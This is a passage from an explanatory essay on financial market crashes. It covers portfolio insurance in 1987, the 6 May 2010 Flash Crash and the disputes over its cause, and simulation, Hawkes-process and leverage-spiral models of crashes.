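Standard theory predicted a far smaller effect. Foresight's *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability* (2011), a review by the economist Hayne Leland for a UK government project, reports that portfolio insurers sold about $6 billion on 19 October, less than 0.2% of the value of US shares. In a conventional model, where investors' expectations do not depend on the price, a sale of that size lowers prices by about 0.01%. The gain would then be only about 0.002, and portfolio insurance would be harmless.

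Gennotte and Leland's *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990) explains the difference by dropping the assumption about expectations. In their model, some investors know more about what shares are worth, and the rest try to learn it from the price. Since informed investors sell when they have bad news, a falling price makes everybody else more pessimistic. If buyers don't know that an automatic rule is causing the sales, they mistake the sales for a sign of bad news and hold back. Prices then fall further, and the rule requires more sales.

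If enough buyers hold back, the gain rises above 1 even though the selling rule has not changed. The price then cannot settle, because any further fall brings out more shares for sale than buyers want. It has to drop until the funds have less left to sell or the shares are cheap enough to attract more buyers. Krause's university lecture slides, *Hedging and market crashes*, show this as a demand curve that bends backwards. As investors' information gets slightly worse, the price slides down the curve to the bend, then jumps to a much lower point. Gennotte and Leland found that such a jump could happen even when funds did relatively little hedging (selling to protect themselves).

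In their calibrated example, the sales move the price almost 99% less if buyers know that the sellers have no bad news. Leland points to a sale exactly a year after the crash, when the Japanese government sold over $24 billion of shares in the telephone company NTT in one day. That was four times what portfolio insurers had sold on 19 October, yet the price hardly moved. Buyers knew that the government was privatising the company, but they had also had time to find the money, so the example can't separate the benefit of knowing the seller's reason from that of advance notice.

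Before the crash, some brokers for portfolio insurers were already using "sunshine trading", in which they announced a large order, waited for a set time and then auctioned it. An insured fund cannot announce the exact size of its next sale, because that depends on the price, but it could publish its trading rule and the amount of money managed under it.

Leland's explanation calls for some caution because his firm, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, was the largest portfolio insurer. It also needs to account for the traders who foresaw the forced sales and sold ahead of them. Disclosure would help only if it attracted more buyers than early sellers.

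The slow recovery fits the model better. If dealers had simply run out of money, prices should have recovered within days. Instead, the Dow settled between 1,900 and 2,000 in late 1987, well below its level of about 2,250 before Black Monday (19 October). Leland concludes that investors still believed there had been bad news. But shares may also have been too expensive beforehand, and the Task Force thought prices in August had been hard to justify.

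### Roll's comparison of countries

Portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice, yet share prices fell almost everywhere. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 stock markets and found that 19 had fallen by more than 20%. The US fall was the fifth smallest in local currencies. Severe declines began on 19 October in Asian markets outside Japan, followed by several European markets, then North America and finally Japan. In a later article, *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies* (1989), Roll argued that such similar falls cast doubt on any explanation confined to one country.

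Foreign markets fell before New York opened on 19 October, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the crash began abroad. US prices had already fallen by about 10% between Wednesday and Friday. Asian markets had closed for the weekend before New York's record fall in points on Friday, so Monday was their first chance to react. A storm had shut London on Friday. The Task Force thought that New York's importance made falls abroad predictable.

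That does not explain why so many markets fell further than New York. Foreign investors may have mistaken the American sales for bad news, as the buyers do in Gennotte and Leland's model, and smaller markets may have had fewer people ready to buy. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither shows how much portfolio insurance contributed to the falls.

Roll's ranking covers the whole decline, but the best evidence against portfolio insurance concerns the speed of the decline and the breakdown of the link between futures and shares. Automatic selling could have turned a worldwide fall that would otherwise have taken weeks into a two-day crash. A column in the Los Angeles Times (1988) introducing Roll's work noted that none of the US reports recommending restrictions on computerised trading claimed that the restrictions would have prevented the crash.

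Daily trading records do not settle the matter either. *Program Trading and Market Volatility* (Grossman, 1988) examined ten months of data on program trading, the computer-assisted trading of whole baskets of shares, and found that prices were not systematically more volatile on days with more of it. But daily totals can miss bursts of selling within a day, and the Task Force found that the timing of arbitrage mattered more than its daily volume. A rule that is harmless on ordinary days may also have very different effects after a 10% fall.

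More recent work suggests that the sales were large enough to matter. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) estimates price impact using "business time", which counts market events instead of seconds. By that estimate, seemingly small imbalances between buyers and sellers can produce crashes as large as those observed. This answers the objection that $6 billion was too little to move the US market, but not Roll's question about the rest of the world.

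### When too many funds follow the same rule

Portfolio insurance failed to deliver the protection it promised, whatever share of the fall it caused. The Task Force estimated that the insurers' rules required $20–30 billion of sales over the few days of the crash, far more than the market could absorb. Leland recalls that on 19 October insurers wanted to sell almost three times as much as they managed to. His firm's trader feared that placing every order would send the futures price to zero, and was advised to hold back.

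The fund in the earlier example can sell 12 of its shares without much trouble if it acts alone. If others follow the same rule, its ability to sell depends on how much they have to sell and how many investors will buy. No fund could have checked this in 1987, because nobody knew how much money was following the rule. *A Leverage-Based Measure of Financial Instability* (Adrian, Borowiecki and Tepper, 2014) later applied similar reasoning to investors who borrow, calculating the smallest market that can support a given amount of borrowing.

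The Task Force recommended coordinated trading halts, and exchanges later adopted them. Pension funds largely stopped running portfolio insurance themselves, though other funds and exchanges still use rules that sell automatically. Many investors now get similar protection from products backed by put options from banks. The banks protect themselves against losses on those options by selling as prices fall.

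## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and the dispute over its cause

By 2010, programs trading through electronic order books had replaced most of the specialists and printers that handled orders in 1987, and a fall that had once taken days could happen in minutes. On the afternoon of Thursday 6 May, the Dow dropped to about 9% below its previous close, then recovered most of the loss in about half an hour.

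The standard account of the crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which traces it to one fund group's automated sale of futures. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, wrote the report with the SEC and released the final version on 30 September 2010. Economists, the futures exchange and US prosecutors have since differed on how much of the crash the sale explains.

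### From 2:32 to 3:08

Share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. The crash began in the E-mini, an electronic futures contract on the S&P 500. Each contract was worth about $55,000 at the time. By 2:30 pm in New York, waiting buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The group had set the program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. The group had made a similar sale within the previous year using human traders and several programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

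High-frequency traders, whose programs act within milliseconds and hold positions only briefly, bought many of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs bought others and sold shares, which spread the selling to the stock market, as arbitrage had in 1987. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought. With few other buyers, they increasingly traded with one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

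By 2:45:28, the whole book contained bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. This safeguard, called Stop Logic, takes effect when a chain of stop orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points, or about half a percent. Traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. The exchange restarted trading with an auction, like the one it holds every morning. The price then steadied and soon began to rise.

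Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling. Firms that normally bid for them had programs that stopped automatically after large price moves so that staff could check for problems. Meanwhile, the falling prices triggered small investors' stop orders. Some market makers had to keep offers open at all times and met this duty with stub quotes, which are offers they expect nobody to accept, such as to buy a share for one cent or sell one for $100,000. Once the better offers had gone, market orders were filled at the stub quotes. Some shares in Accenture, a consulting firm whose stock had been trading at about $40, sold for a cent.

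Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, the E-mini and most shares had nearly returned to their earlier prices. The exchanges cancelled the trades that were at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, but a sale at a 55% discount stood. Regulators later introduced trading halts for single shares.

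Hardly anyone disputes this sequence, or that the market ran short of buyers. The dispute is over why the buyers left and whether the crash would have happened without the fund group's program. Even Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

### Why a rule tied to volume speeds up

Traders often sell a fixed share of trading volume to avoid moving the price, because heavy trading usually means that many people are willing to buy. This approach can fail when the same contracts keep changing hands.

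Suppose all other trading in a market comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times, counting the program's own sale, before it reaches somebody who keeps it. If *V* contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 0.09*V* in the next, which adds 0.09*mV* to that minute's volume. The feedback gain is therefore 0.09*m*, and if it is below 1, volume settles at 10,000 / (1 − 0.09*m*).

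| Times each contract changes hands | Feedback gain | Market volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 18,200 | 1,640 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | keeps rising | keep rising |

The same number of people want to own the contract in every row. The program sells nine times as fast in the third row as in the first only because other machines are trading its contracts among themselves.

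In the three days before the crash, an average of about 5,900 E-minis traded per minute. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 a minute and needed more than two hours to finish. Instead it sold about 35,000 in the first 13 and a half minutes, or 2,600 a minute, which implies a market volume of roughly 29,000 a minute. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post on the official report, attributes the crash to this loop. But resale cannot account for all of the extra volume, because other investors were also selling heavily. The program would therefore have sped up even without resale by machines.

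### Objections from the exchange and the seller

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), replied to the official report the day after its release and denied that the E-mini had caused the crash. *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010) reproduces the company's description of the 75,000 contracts as a genuine hedge for part of a $75 billion portfolio. They made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini trading, and the program sold more than half of them while the price was rising.

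The program sold about 40,000 contracts after the five-second pause, at a faster rate than before it, and the price still rose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sale was simply too big. CME Group credited the pause with giving traders time to enter the orders that led to the recovery. That is plausible, but one pause isn't enough evidence to tell whether the price would have recovered anyway once it had fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters. CME Group also had an interest in the answer, since it ran the market where the crash began. It wanted the stock exchanges to abolish stub quotes and to agree in advance on which trades they would cancel.

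The official report did not name the seller, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The firm said it was one of many trading E-minis that afternoon. Nanex, a market data company, argued in the firm's defence that the program never submitted an order that would trade immediately. If so, the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, and could not have used up the bids in the book. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which do use up bids.

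### How the high-frequency traders behaved

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2017), is the most detailed study of the E-mini that day. It uses a record of every trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts, which identified the buyer's and seller's accounts and showed which side had accepted the other's offer. The study is not independent of the official report, because all four economists had worked for the CFTC or under contract to it, and the regulators based part of the report on an early version of the study.

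Nobody in the E-mini market has to register as a market maker, so Kirilenko and colleagues used trading data from the three days before the crash to find accounts that behaved like one. These accounts bought and sold all day but held little at any moment, and their closing positions averaged no more than 5% of their daily volume. The researchers called the 16 busiest accounts "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 190 on an average day, "Market Makers". The High Frequency Traders handled 34% of all trading, and the Market Makers handled about 10%.

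The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. During the fall, investors reducing their positions for the day sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought. The high-frequency traders and market makers had never shown any willingness to hold that many. Most of the excess went to other traders, who were probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time. The method used to select the two groups' roughly 206 accounts guarantees that they held little before the crash, but it doesn't limit their holdings on 6 May, so their small holdings that day are not a product of the selection.

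Kirilenko and colleagues then compared each group's purchases with price changes, second by second. Market makers tended to buy while the price was falling, whereas high-frequency traders tended to buy as it rose and sell as it fell. High-frequency traders often took the last offers at an old price just before it changed. They made 58% of the purchases that accepted a standing offer in the last 100 contracts traded before the asking price rose, compared with their usual 34%. Their share dropped to 15% immediately after the rise.

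The high-frequency traders hardly changed this behaviour during the crash. In the statistical model, only one of the terms comparing the fall with ordinary trading showed a significant difference for them. The market makers' behaviour did change, and the regulators found that fewer of them were active.

An earlier draft, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The published version reports only that their trading pattern stayed the same. These statements could both be true, because a program that sells just ahead of a falling price takes a small profit from slower traders on a normal day but pushes the price down further in a market without buyers. However, the traders' holdings and the price affect each other within the same second, so the study cannot measure how much of the fall their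 selling caused.

### Order flow that drives market makers out

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, argue that the trouble began well before 2:32. A market maker loses money when it trades with people who know more than it does, because the price tends to drop after it buys from them and rise after it sells to them. Easley and colleagues call orders from these better-informed traders toxic. A market maker can't tell which customers are better informed, but it can see when most customers want to trade in the same direction.

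Their measure, known as VPIN, tracks this imbalance. It divides trading into blocks of equal volume, so that a busy minute counts for more than a quiet one, and estimates how much of each block was buying and how much was selling. The difference between the two, as a share of the block, is then averaged over recent blocks:

VPIN = average of |purchases − sales| / block size

A block of 1,000 contracts with 600 sales and 400 purchases contributes 0.2 to the VPIN average. VPIN is 0 if buying and selling balance in every block and 1 if every block is entirely one-sided. *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2012) presents VPIN as a useful indicator of short-term volatility.

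Easley and colleagues found that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the crash. They argue that market makers were losing money to toxic orders and eventually left, and that the crash might not have happened if they had stayed. Each departure leaves the remaining market makers facing more of the selling, so more of them leave. The magazine strategy+business reported that the three economists had applied for a patent on the measure and were urging regulators to use it as an early warning.

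Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, calculated VPIN themselves and found that it reached its record high after the crash, not before, and that it predicted short-term volatility poorly. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied, in a rejoinder with the same title, that their critics had tested a method they did not recommend.

Much of this dispute depends on how to tell purchases from sales. Easley and colleagues classify trades in bulk, by how far the price moved over a short interval. If it dropped sharply, they count most of the trading in that interval as selling. Andersen and Bondarenko tested this method in a follow-up paper, *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals*, using E-mini data that showed who had accepted whose offer. They found it less accurate than the much older tick rule, which counts a trade as a purchase if the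 price has just gone up and as a sale if it has just gone down. They concluded that VPIN predicts volatility only because volatile prices distort the classification. If they are right, a high VPIN mostly shows that prices have already been moving a lot, and it would have given little useful warning on 6 May.

This criticism does not refute the broader idea that one-sided selling drove market makers out. That may well have happened, since the order book emptied and market makers changed their behaviour. Testing it would require records of when each market maker withdrew its bids and how much it had lost by then.

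### A broken link between markets

In 2010, the same US share could trade on many competing exchanges and private trading systems, while stock-index futures traded in Chicago. As long as arbitrageurs keep prices in these markets in line, a seller in one benefits from buyers in the others.

In the first section's order book, selling 1,000 shares used up every bid and lowered the price to $9.50. Ten copies of that book, linked by arbitrageurs, would contain bids for 3,000 shares at $10.00, so the same sale would not move the price. If the arbitrageurs stopped trading, the seller would again have only the bids in one book.

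Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash* (not Kirilenko and colleagues' paper of the same name), argue that the links between markets broke on 6 May. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article about their work, prices for the same stock on different venues stopped matching just before the crash, and the first stocks affected were the first to crash. The usual link between the E-mini and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, may also have failed. The program was selling only E-minis, so its owner would have lost a lot of money because buyers from other markets were missing.

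Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. The timing supports their case, because the mismatches came before the crash and so could not have resulted from it. But the mismatches and the crash could have had the same cause. Arbitrage is riskier when prices move quickly, since one price may change before the trader has completed both halves of the trade. The stocks under the most pressure would then lose their arbitrageurs first and also fall first.

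Their explanation also seems to conflict with Kirilenko and colleagues' finding that probable arbitrageurs bought most of the excess E-minis. Both can be true if arbitrageurs bought in the early minutes and stopped shortly before 2:45, much as they stopped buying in 1987 when New York's order system became overloaded.

### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao at the request of the United States. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade.

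Sarao used a program that placed several large sell orders slightly above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they were almost never filled. The orders made it look as if heavy selling was coming, and some other traders' programs responded by selling or lowering their bids. Sarao could then profit from the fall in price. Prosecutors said that on 6 May his fake orders were worth $170–200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the E-mini book. He changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times.

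The CFTC alleged that Navinder Sarao's spoofing had contributed to the order imbalance behind the crash, although its 2010 report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Neither offence required prosecutors to prove that he had caused the crash.

There are good reasons to doubt that he caused the crash. His program stopped at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. The fund group's program sold about $1.9 billion of real contracts before the pause, roughly ten times the value of his fake orders. Economists who have examined the complete order book think it highly unlikely that his orders were the cause. The orders could still have slightly weakened an already weak market, because two and a half hours of apparent selling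 pressure might have discouraged some buyers from leaving bids in the book that would have helped at 2:45.

### Which records could decide

Each explanation relies on data that leave out something needed to assess the others. Kirilenko and colleagues could identify every E-mini account but saw only completed trades, so their data show neither Sarao's fake orders nor the bids that market makers withdrew. They also could not track arbitrageurs' trades in the stock market. Records of prices on several venues, such as those Menkveld and Yueshen compared, show when prices diverged but not which firms had stopped trading.

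A fuller test would need records of every order in both futures and shares, including cancelled ones, with a code for each account and times from clocks that agree to within a few milliseconds. Researchers could then check whether bids tended to disappear after market makers' losses, after arbitrageurs left, or after Sarao's program moved its orders. The CFTC can obtain such records for the E-mini. No equivalent records existed for US shares in 2010, and the SEC didn't order the exchanges to build a system to collect them until 2012.

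These records would show the order of events, but not what the price would have done if the fund group had again spread its sale over five hours. Some researchers have tried to find out by simulating the crash, which lets them remove one trader and rerun the afternoon.

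## Models of sudden market crashes, 1999–2022

A simulated crash can help explain a real one only if the simulated market works in a similar way. Researchers disagree about where the feedback in a crash comes from. In some models it comes from traders' rules, and in others from the timing of trades, borrowed money or the order book.

### Value traders and trend followers

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many programmed participants interact while the researcher observes the collective result. An early and influential financial example is the model that Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi published in 1999. Its value traders buy when the price is below what the asset is worth and sell when it is above. Its trend followers buy after a rise and sell after a fall. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, give a simplified version of the pricing rule:

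(next price − price) / price = α × [*F* × (value − price) + *C* × (price − previous price)] + noise

*F* is the number of value traders, *C* is the number of trend followers, and α sets how far their orders move the price. The trend followers create a feedback loop. If the price drops by $1, their selling lowers it by roughly another α × *C* × price dollars, and this amount is their feedback gain. Suppose the asset is worth $100, a shock lowers the price to $99, and value traders correct a tenth of any mispricing at each step:

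| Trend followers' gain | Lowest price with value traders | Lowest price without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $98.54 | $98.00 |
| 0.9 | $97.41 | $90.00 |
| 1.1 | swings keep growing | keeps falling |

Value traders make a gain of 0.9 much less dangerous, but they cannot stabilise the market once the gain passes 1. The price then swings above and below the asset's value, by more each time.

In Lux and Marchesi's model, traders can switch groups, so the gain rises and falls as trend following becomes more or less popular. A quiet market can therefore turn turbulent for a while without any news. In models of this kind, as in real markets, turbulent periods cluster and very large moves are much more common than a bell curve would predict. In both, a move twice as large is only about eight times as rare. But these models set prices with a single equation instead of an order book, so they cannot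 show what happens when buyers run out.

### One step in a simulated order book

After 2010, researchers built models in which simulated traders send orders to a working order book. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012), in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, gave each class of trader its own speed and order-placing habits. The review *Limit Order Book Simulations* (2024) counts six classes, from slow fundamental traders to high-frequency traders. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) reuses these traders. Its fundamental traders act about once a minute and can hold any number of contracts, while its market makers act every 20 seconds and can hold at most 120 contracts, long or short.

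Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2022), in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, published their traders' rules in full. Each step of their simulation represents 100 milliseconds, so a nine-hour trading day takes 324,000 steps. One step goes like this:

1. Every trader reads the current price, which is halfway between the best bid and the best offer.
2. Each value trader measures the gap *d* between the price and the asset's value. The trader sends a market order with probability (κ₁*d* + κ₂*d*³) / *N*, where *N* is the number of value traders. Because of the cubed term, they respond much more strongly to large gaps. Value traders skip most steps and check the price only at set intervals.
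3. Each trend follower updates its trend signal to (1 − *a*) × old signal + *a* × latest price change. A stronger signal makes it more likely to trade in the direction of the trend, up to a ceiling. The fast group has an *a* of 0.9 and reacts almost entirely to the latest change, while the slow group has an *a* of 0.01 and averages over many.
4. Noise traders, who stand for everybody else, buy or sell at random.
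5. Each market maker checks its inventory. If this is below the limit, it may post a bid and an offer on either side of the price. If it has reached the limit, it cancels its quotes and sends market orders at every step until its inventory is back at a safe level. It then stops trading for a fixed time.
6. The exchange matches the orders and publishes the new book.

The fifth rule can turn a market maker from a buyer into a seller. If a large fund sells steadily and one market maker reaches its limit, that market maker withdraws its bids and starts selling. Some of what it sells goes to other market makers, who then reach their own limits sooner. With fewer bids left in the order book, the price falls further, and the fast trend followers start selling too. The fall ends when the price is far enough below value for the value traders to buy.

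Gao and colleagues adjusted seven of the model's settings until its prices resembled those of the E-mini. When they added a seller that imitated the fund group's program of 6 May 2010, the simulated price crashed. The crash was shallower when value traders checked the price more often. Its depth also depended on the seller's share of trading volume and the market makers' inventory limit, but raising either one deepened the crash in some ranges and made it shallower in others. A higher limit lets a market maker absorb more selling but leaves it with more to sell when it reaches the limit, which may explain why raising the limit does not always help.

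They also simulated much smaller crashes, which they provoked with a trader designed to cause price shocks. The inventory limit again affected the frequency and depth of the crashes, but the value traders' speed had no obvious effect. A remedy for large crashes may therefore have no effect on small ones.

### Crashes with and without high-frequency traders

*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) removes high-frequency traders from a model market to test whether they cause flash crashes. The market has 10,000 slow traders and 100 high-frequency traders. The slow traders switch between value trading and trend following, depending on which has been more profitable. Each high-frequency trader acts only after the price changes by more than its own threshold. The high-frequency traders place their orders after the slow traders, choose at random whether to buy or sell,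 and size their orders to match what is available on the other side of the book.

The researchers ran the simulated market 50 times, each time for 1,200 one-minute sessions. They defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% that reversed within 30 minutes. Runs with high-frequency traders had an average of 8.8 flash crashes, while runs without them had none.

The traders choose sides at random, but they can still cause a crash because only a few of them are active after a small price change. The chance that all the active traders sell is one in eight if there are three of them and about one in 1,000 if there are ten. When most of them sell while the slow traders are mostly buying, and the gap between bids and offers is wide, the price can plunge. The plunge crosses many more traders' thresholds and makes them active. Their orders split more evenly between buying and selling, and the price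 recovers.

Jacob Leal and colleagues also varied how long the high-frequency traders left unfilled orders in the book:

| Sessions before cancelling | Flash crashes per run | Average length, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 20.1 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 24.0 |

Slower cancellation made crashes rarer but longer, because out-of-date orders kept trading near the lowest prices. The total time the market spent in crashes still fell, from 124 minutes per run to about 24. This result supports charging traders for cancelled orders, at least in this model.

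The comparison shows only that high-frequency traders with these rules cause crashes. Real high-frequency traders do not choose at random whether to buy or sell, and many act as market makers. Models with other rules have produced different results. Veryzhenko and Oriol's *Post Flash Crash Recovery* lists studies in which high-frequency traders make crashes more likely and others that reach different conclusions about their role.

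### Trades that trigger trades

A Hawkes process leaves out the traders altogether and describes only when events happen. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a market, the events are usually trades or price changes, and each one temporarily raises the chance of more. In the version that Filimonov and Sornette used, the expected number of events per second at time *t* is

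λ(*t*) = μ + Σ *nβ*e^(−*β*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

μ is the rate at which outside causes, such as news, produce events. The sum covers every past event, with *tᵢ* as the time of each. An event raises the rate by *nβ*, and the increase then fades at a speed set by *β*. Over its whole life, each event directly triggers *n* others on average. This number, the branching ratio, is a feedback gain measured in events instead of percentage points. By the same sum as before, an outside event and all the reactions that follow it form a cluster of 1 / (1 − *n*) events on average, which is five when *n* is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, estimates *n* at about 0.80, with reactions that fade within a fraction of a millisecond.

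Filimonov and Sornette thought *n* might give warning of a flash crash. They compared 6 May 2010 with 27 April, when a cut in Greece's credit rating caused a similar price fall on similarly heavy trading. On 27 April, *n* stayed in its normal range, as one would expect if the news was driving prices. On 6 May, it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at 2:45 pm, raising the average cluster from fewer than four events to 20. By 2:30, two minutes before the fund group started its program, *n* was already higher than 95% of normal estimates, although the pace of trading was not yet unusual.

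However, one crash is weak evidence that *n* works as an alarm. Filimonov and Sornette estimated *n* every five minutes, or about 80 times a day, so by definition about four estimates would exceed the 95% level on an ordinary day.

### The dispute over *n* = 1

Filimonov and Sornette's estimates of *n* more than doubled between 1998 and 2007, and they connected the rise with the growth of automated trading. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same futures and found that *n* stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. If they are right, automation only sped up the feedback already present in the market, without making it stronger.

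The two teams made different assumptions about how long an event's influence lasts. Filimonov and Sornette used a formula in which it fades quickly, and fitted it to windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Hardiman and colleagues used two-month periods and a power law, under which a small influence lasts for days. They found that the fastest reactions had become much faster over the years, which could create a false rise in *n*. With the exponent they estimated, about a third of an event's influence comes more than half an hour later if the fastest reactions take a second, but only about an eighth if they take a millisecond. As trading speeds up, a 30-minute window therefore catches more of the influence even if the total stays the same. Hardiman and colleagues confirmed this by testing Filimonov and Sornette's method on artificial data in which *n* was always 1. It gave estimates below 1 that rose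 steadily.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that using long periods creates a worse problem. Some days are several times busier than others, and fitting a Hawkes process can make a busy day look like a long chain of reactions. They generated artificial days with as many price changes as the real ones but with no event triggering another, so the true *n* was 0. When they joined the days into two-month periods, the estimated *n* was close to 1 for almost the whole 14 years. The usual check of whether a model fits its data did not reveal the error.

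Each side has found a real bias in the other's method, and these biases are in opposite directions. Filimonov and Sornette acknowledged in their first paper that short windows probably made their estimates too low. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review, repeats the criticism of their fast-fading formula but credits them with making the question measurable.

Both teams also treated *n* as constant within each period. In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) simulated a process whose *n* is normally 0.65 but briefly rises to 1.35. The standard method gave a typical estimate of 0.96, although the true average was 0.79. By the model's equations, activity would grow about thirtyfold during such a burst, then die down. This pattern resembles a flash crash much more than a market permanently on the edge of a crash does, but both produce nearly the same estimate.

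The way prices are recorded can also distort the method's results. US shares trade on many exchanges, and a central feed combines their best bids and offers. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, studied eight heavily traded shares and found that about half the changes in this feed were brief side effects of how it is constructed. When the price rose by one cent, the feed often recorded two half-cent rises less than a millisecond apart, and the model counted the second as a reaction to the first. This problem does not affect the E-mini estimates, because the E-mini trades on a single exchange.

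Even a correct *n* would not show who is reacting to whom. If a fund splits a large sale into 100 small ones, the trades cluster even though no other trader has responded. Only part of *n* therefore measures the feedback between agents that can cause a cascade.

### Funds that hold the same assets

Portfolio insurers sold in 1987 because they were following a rule they had chosen, but investors who have borrowed can be forced to sell. In 2009, the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen described the resulting "liquidity spirals", in which falling prices cause losses that force borrowers to sell, lowering prices again. Lenders may also respond to volatile prices by demanding more collateral, which forces further sales just as the market becomes less able to absorb them.

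Suppose two funds each have $100 million of assets, bought with $20 million of their own money and $80 million of loans. Their lenders let them hold assets worth up to five times their own money. Fund A owns only shares, and Fund B owns $50 million of shares and $50 million of bonds. Every $1 million of sales lowers an asset's price by 0.1%.

Shares then fall by 5%. Fund A has $95 million of shares and still owes $80 million, which leaves $15 million of its own. It can now hold only $75 million, so it sells $20 million. Fund B has lost half as much and sells $10 million, split equally between shares and bonds. These sales lower prices again:

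| Round | Fall in shares | Fall in bonds | Fund A sells | Fund B sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0% | $20.0m | $10.0m |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.5% | $7.5m | $5.2m |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.3% | $2.6m | $2.0m |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.1% | $0.9m | $0.7m |
| **All rounds** | **8.8%** | **0.9%** | **$31.5m** | **$18.2m** |

Bond prices fall, although nothing has happened to the issuers, because one of the bonds' owners also holds shares. If Fund B did not exist, share prices would fall by 7.7%. A risk manager at Fund A who allowed for the effect of the fund's own sales would expect that decline but be surprised by the rest of the fall in share prices.

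With several assets, the feedback gain depends on how a fall in each asset affects the prices of all of them. At the start of the example, a 1% fall in shares leads to sales that lower shares by 0.5% and bonds by 0.1%, while a 1% fall in bonds lowers each by 0.1%. These four numbers form a matrix, *M*. The gain of the whole system is the largest eigenvalue of *M*, here 0.52, which is the factor by which the falls shrink or grow each round once the ratio between them is steady. Choi and Choi describe the same calculation for losses that spread between institutions. If *H* is the first loss, the total is *H* + *MH* + *M*²*H* + …, which is finite only if the largest eigenvalue is below 1.

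Small changes to the example can make the outcome much worse. If each $1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the gain rises to 1.05. If Fund A's lender also cuts its limit from five times the fund's own money to four, the fund has to sell $35 million in the first round instead of $20 million. If the funds instead kept a safety margin, holding shares worth five times their own money when the lenders' limit was six, shares could fall by 4% before either fund had to sell.

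Rama Cont and Eric Schaanning used a threshold of this kind in a 2017 model of European banks. The banks in the model sell only after losses breach a limit, so a moderate shock may cause no forced sales while a slightly larger one starts a cascade. Losses can also spread between banks that have never lent to each other if they own the same assets.

These models suit crises that last for days, such as October 1987, better than the 20-minute crash of 6 May 2010, because lenders usually need hours to demand more collateral. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* connects the two timescales by combining a simulated order book with funds that have overlapping holdings, so a flash crash in one asset can force a fund to sell others. To use such a model, regulators would need to know each fund's holdings and debts, which they often learn only after a delay.

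### Order books that empty as prices move

A crash can also develop without anyone selling in response to falling prices. In *Endogenous Liquidity Crises*, Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2019) found in market data that liquidity tends to decline after volatile periods and after strong price trends. This fits the loop Bouchaud had described.

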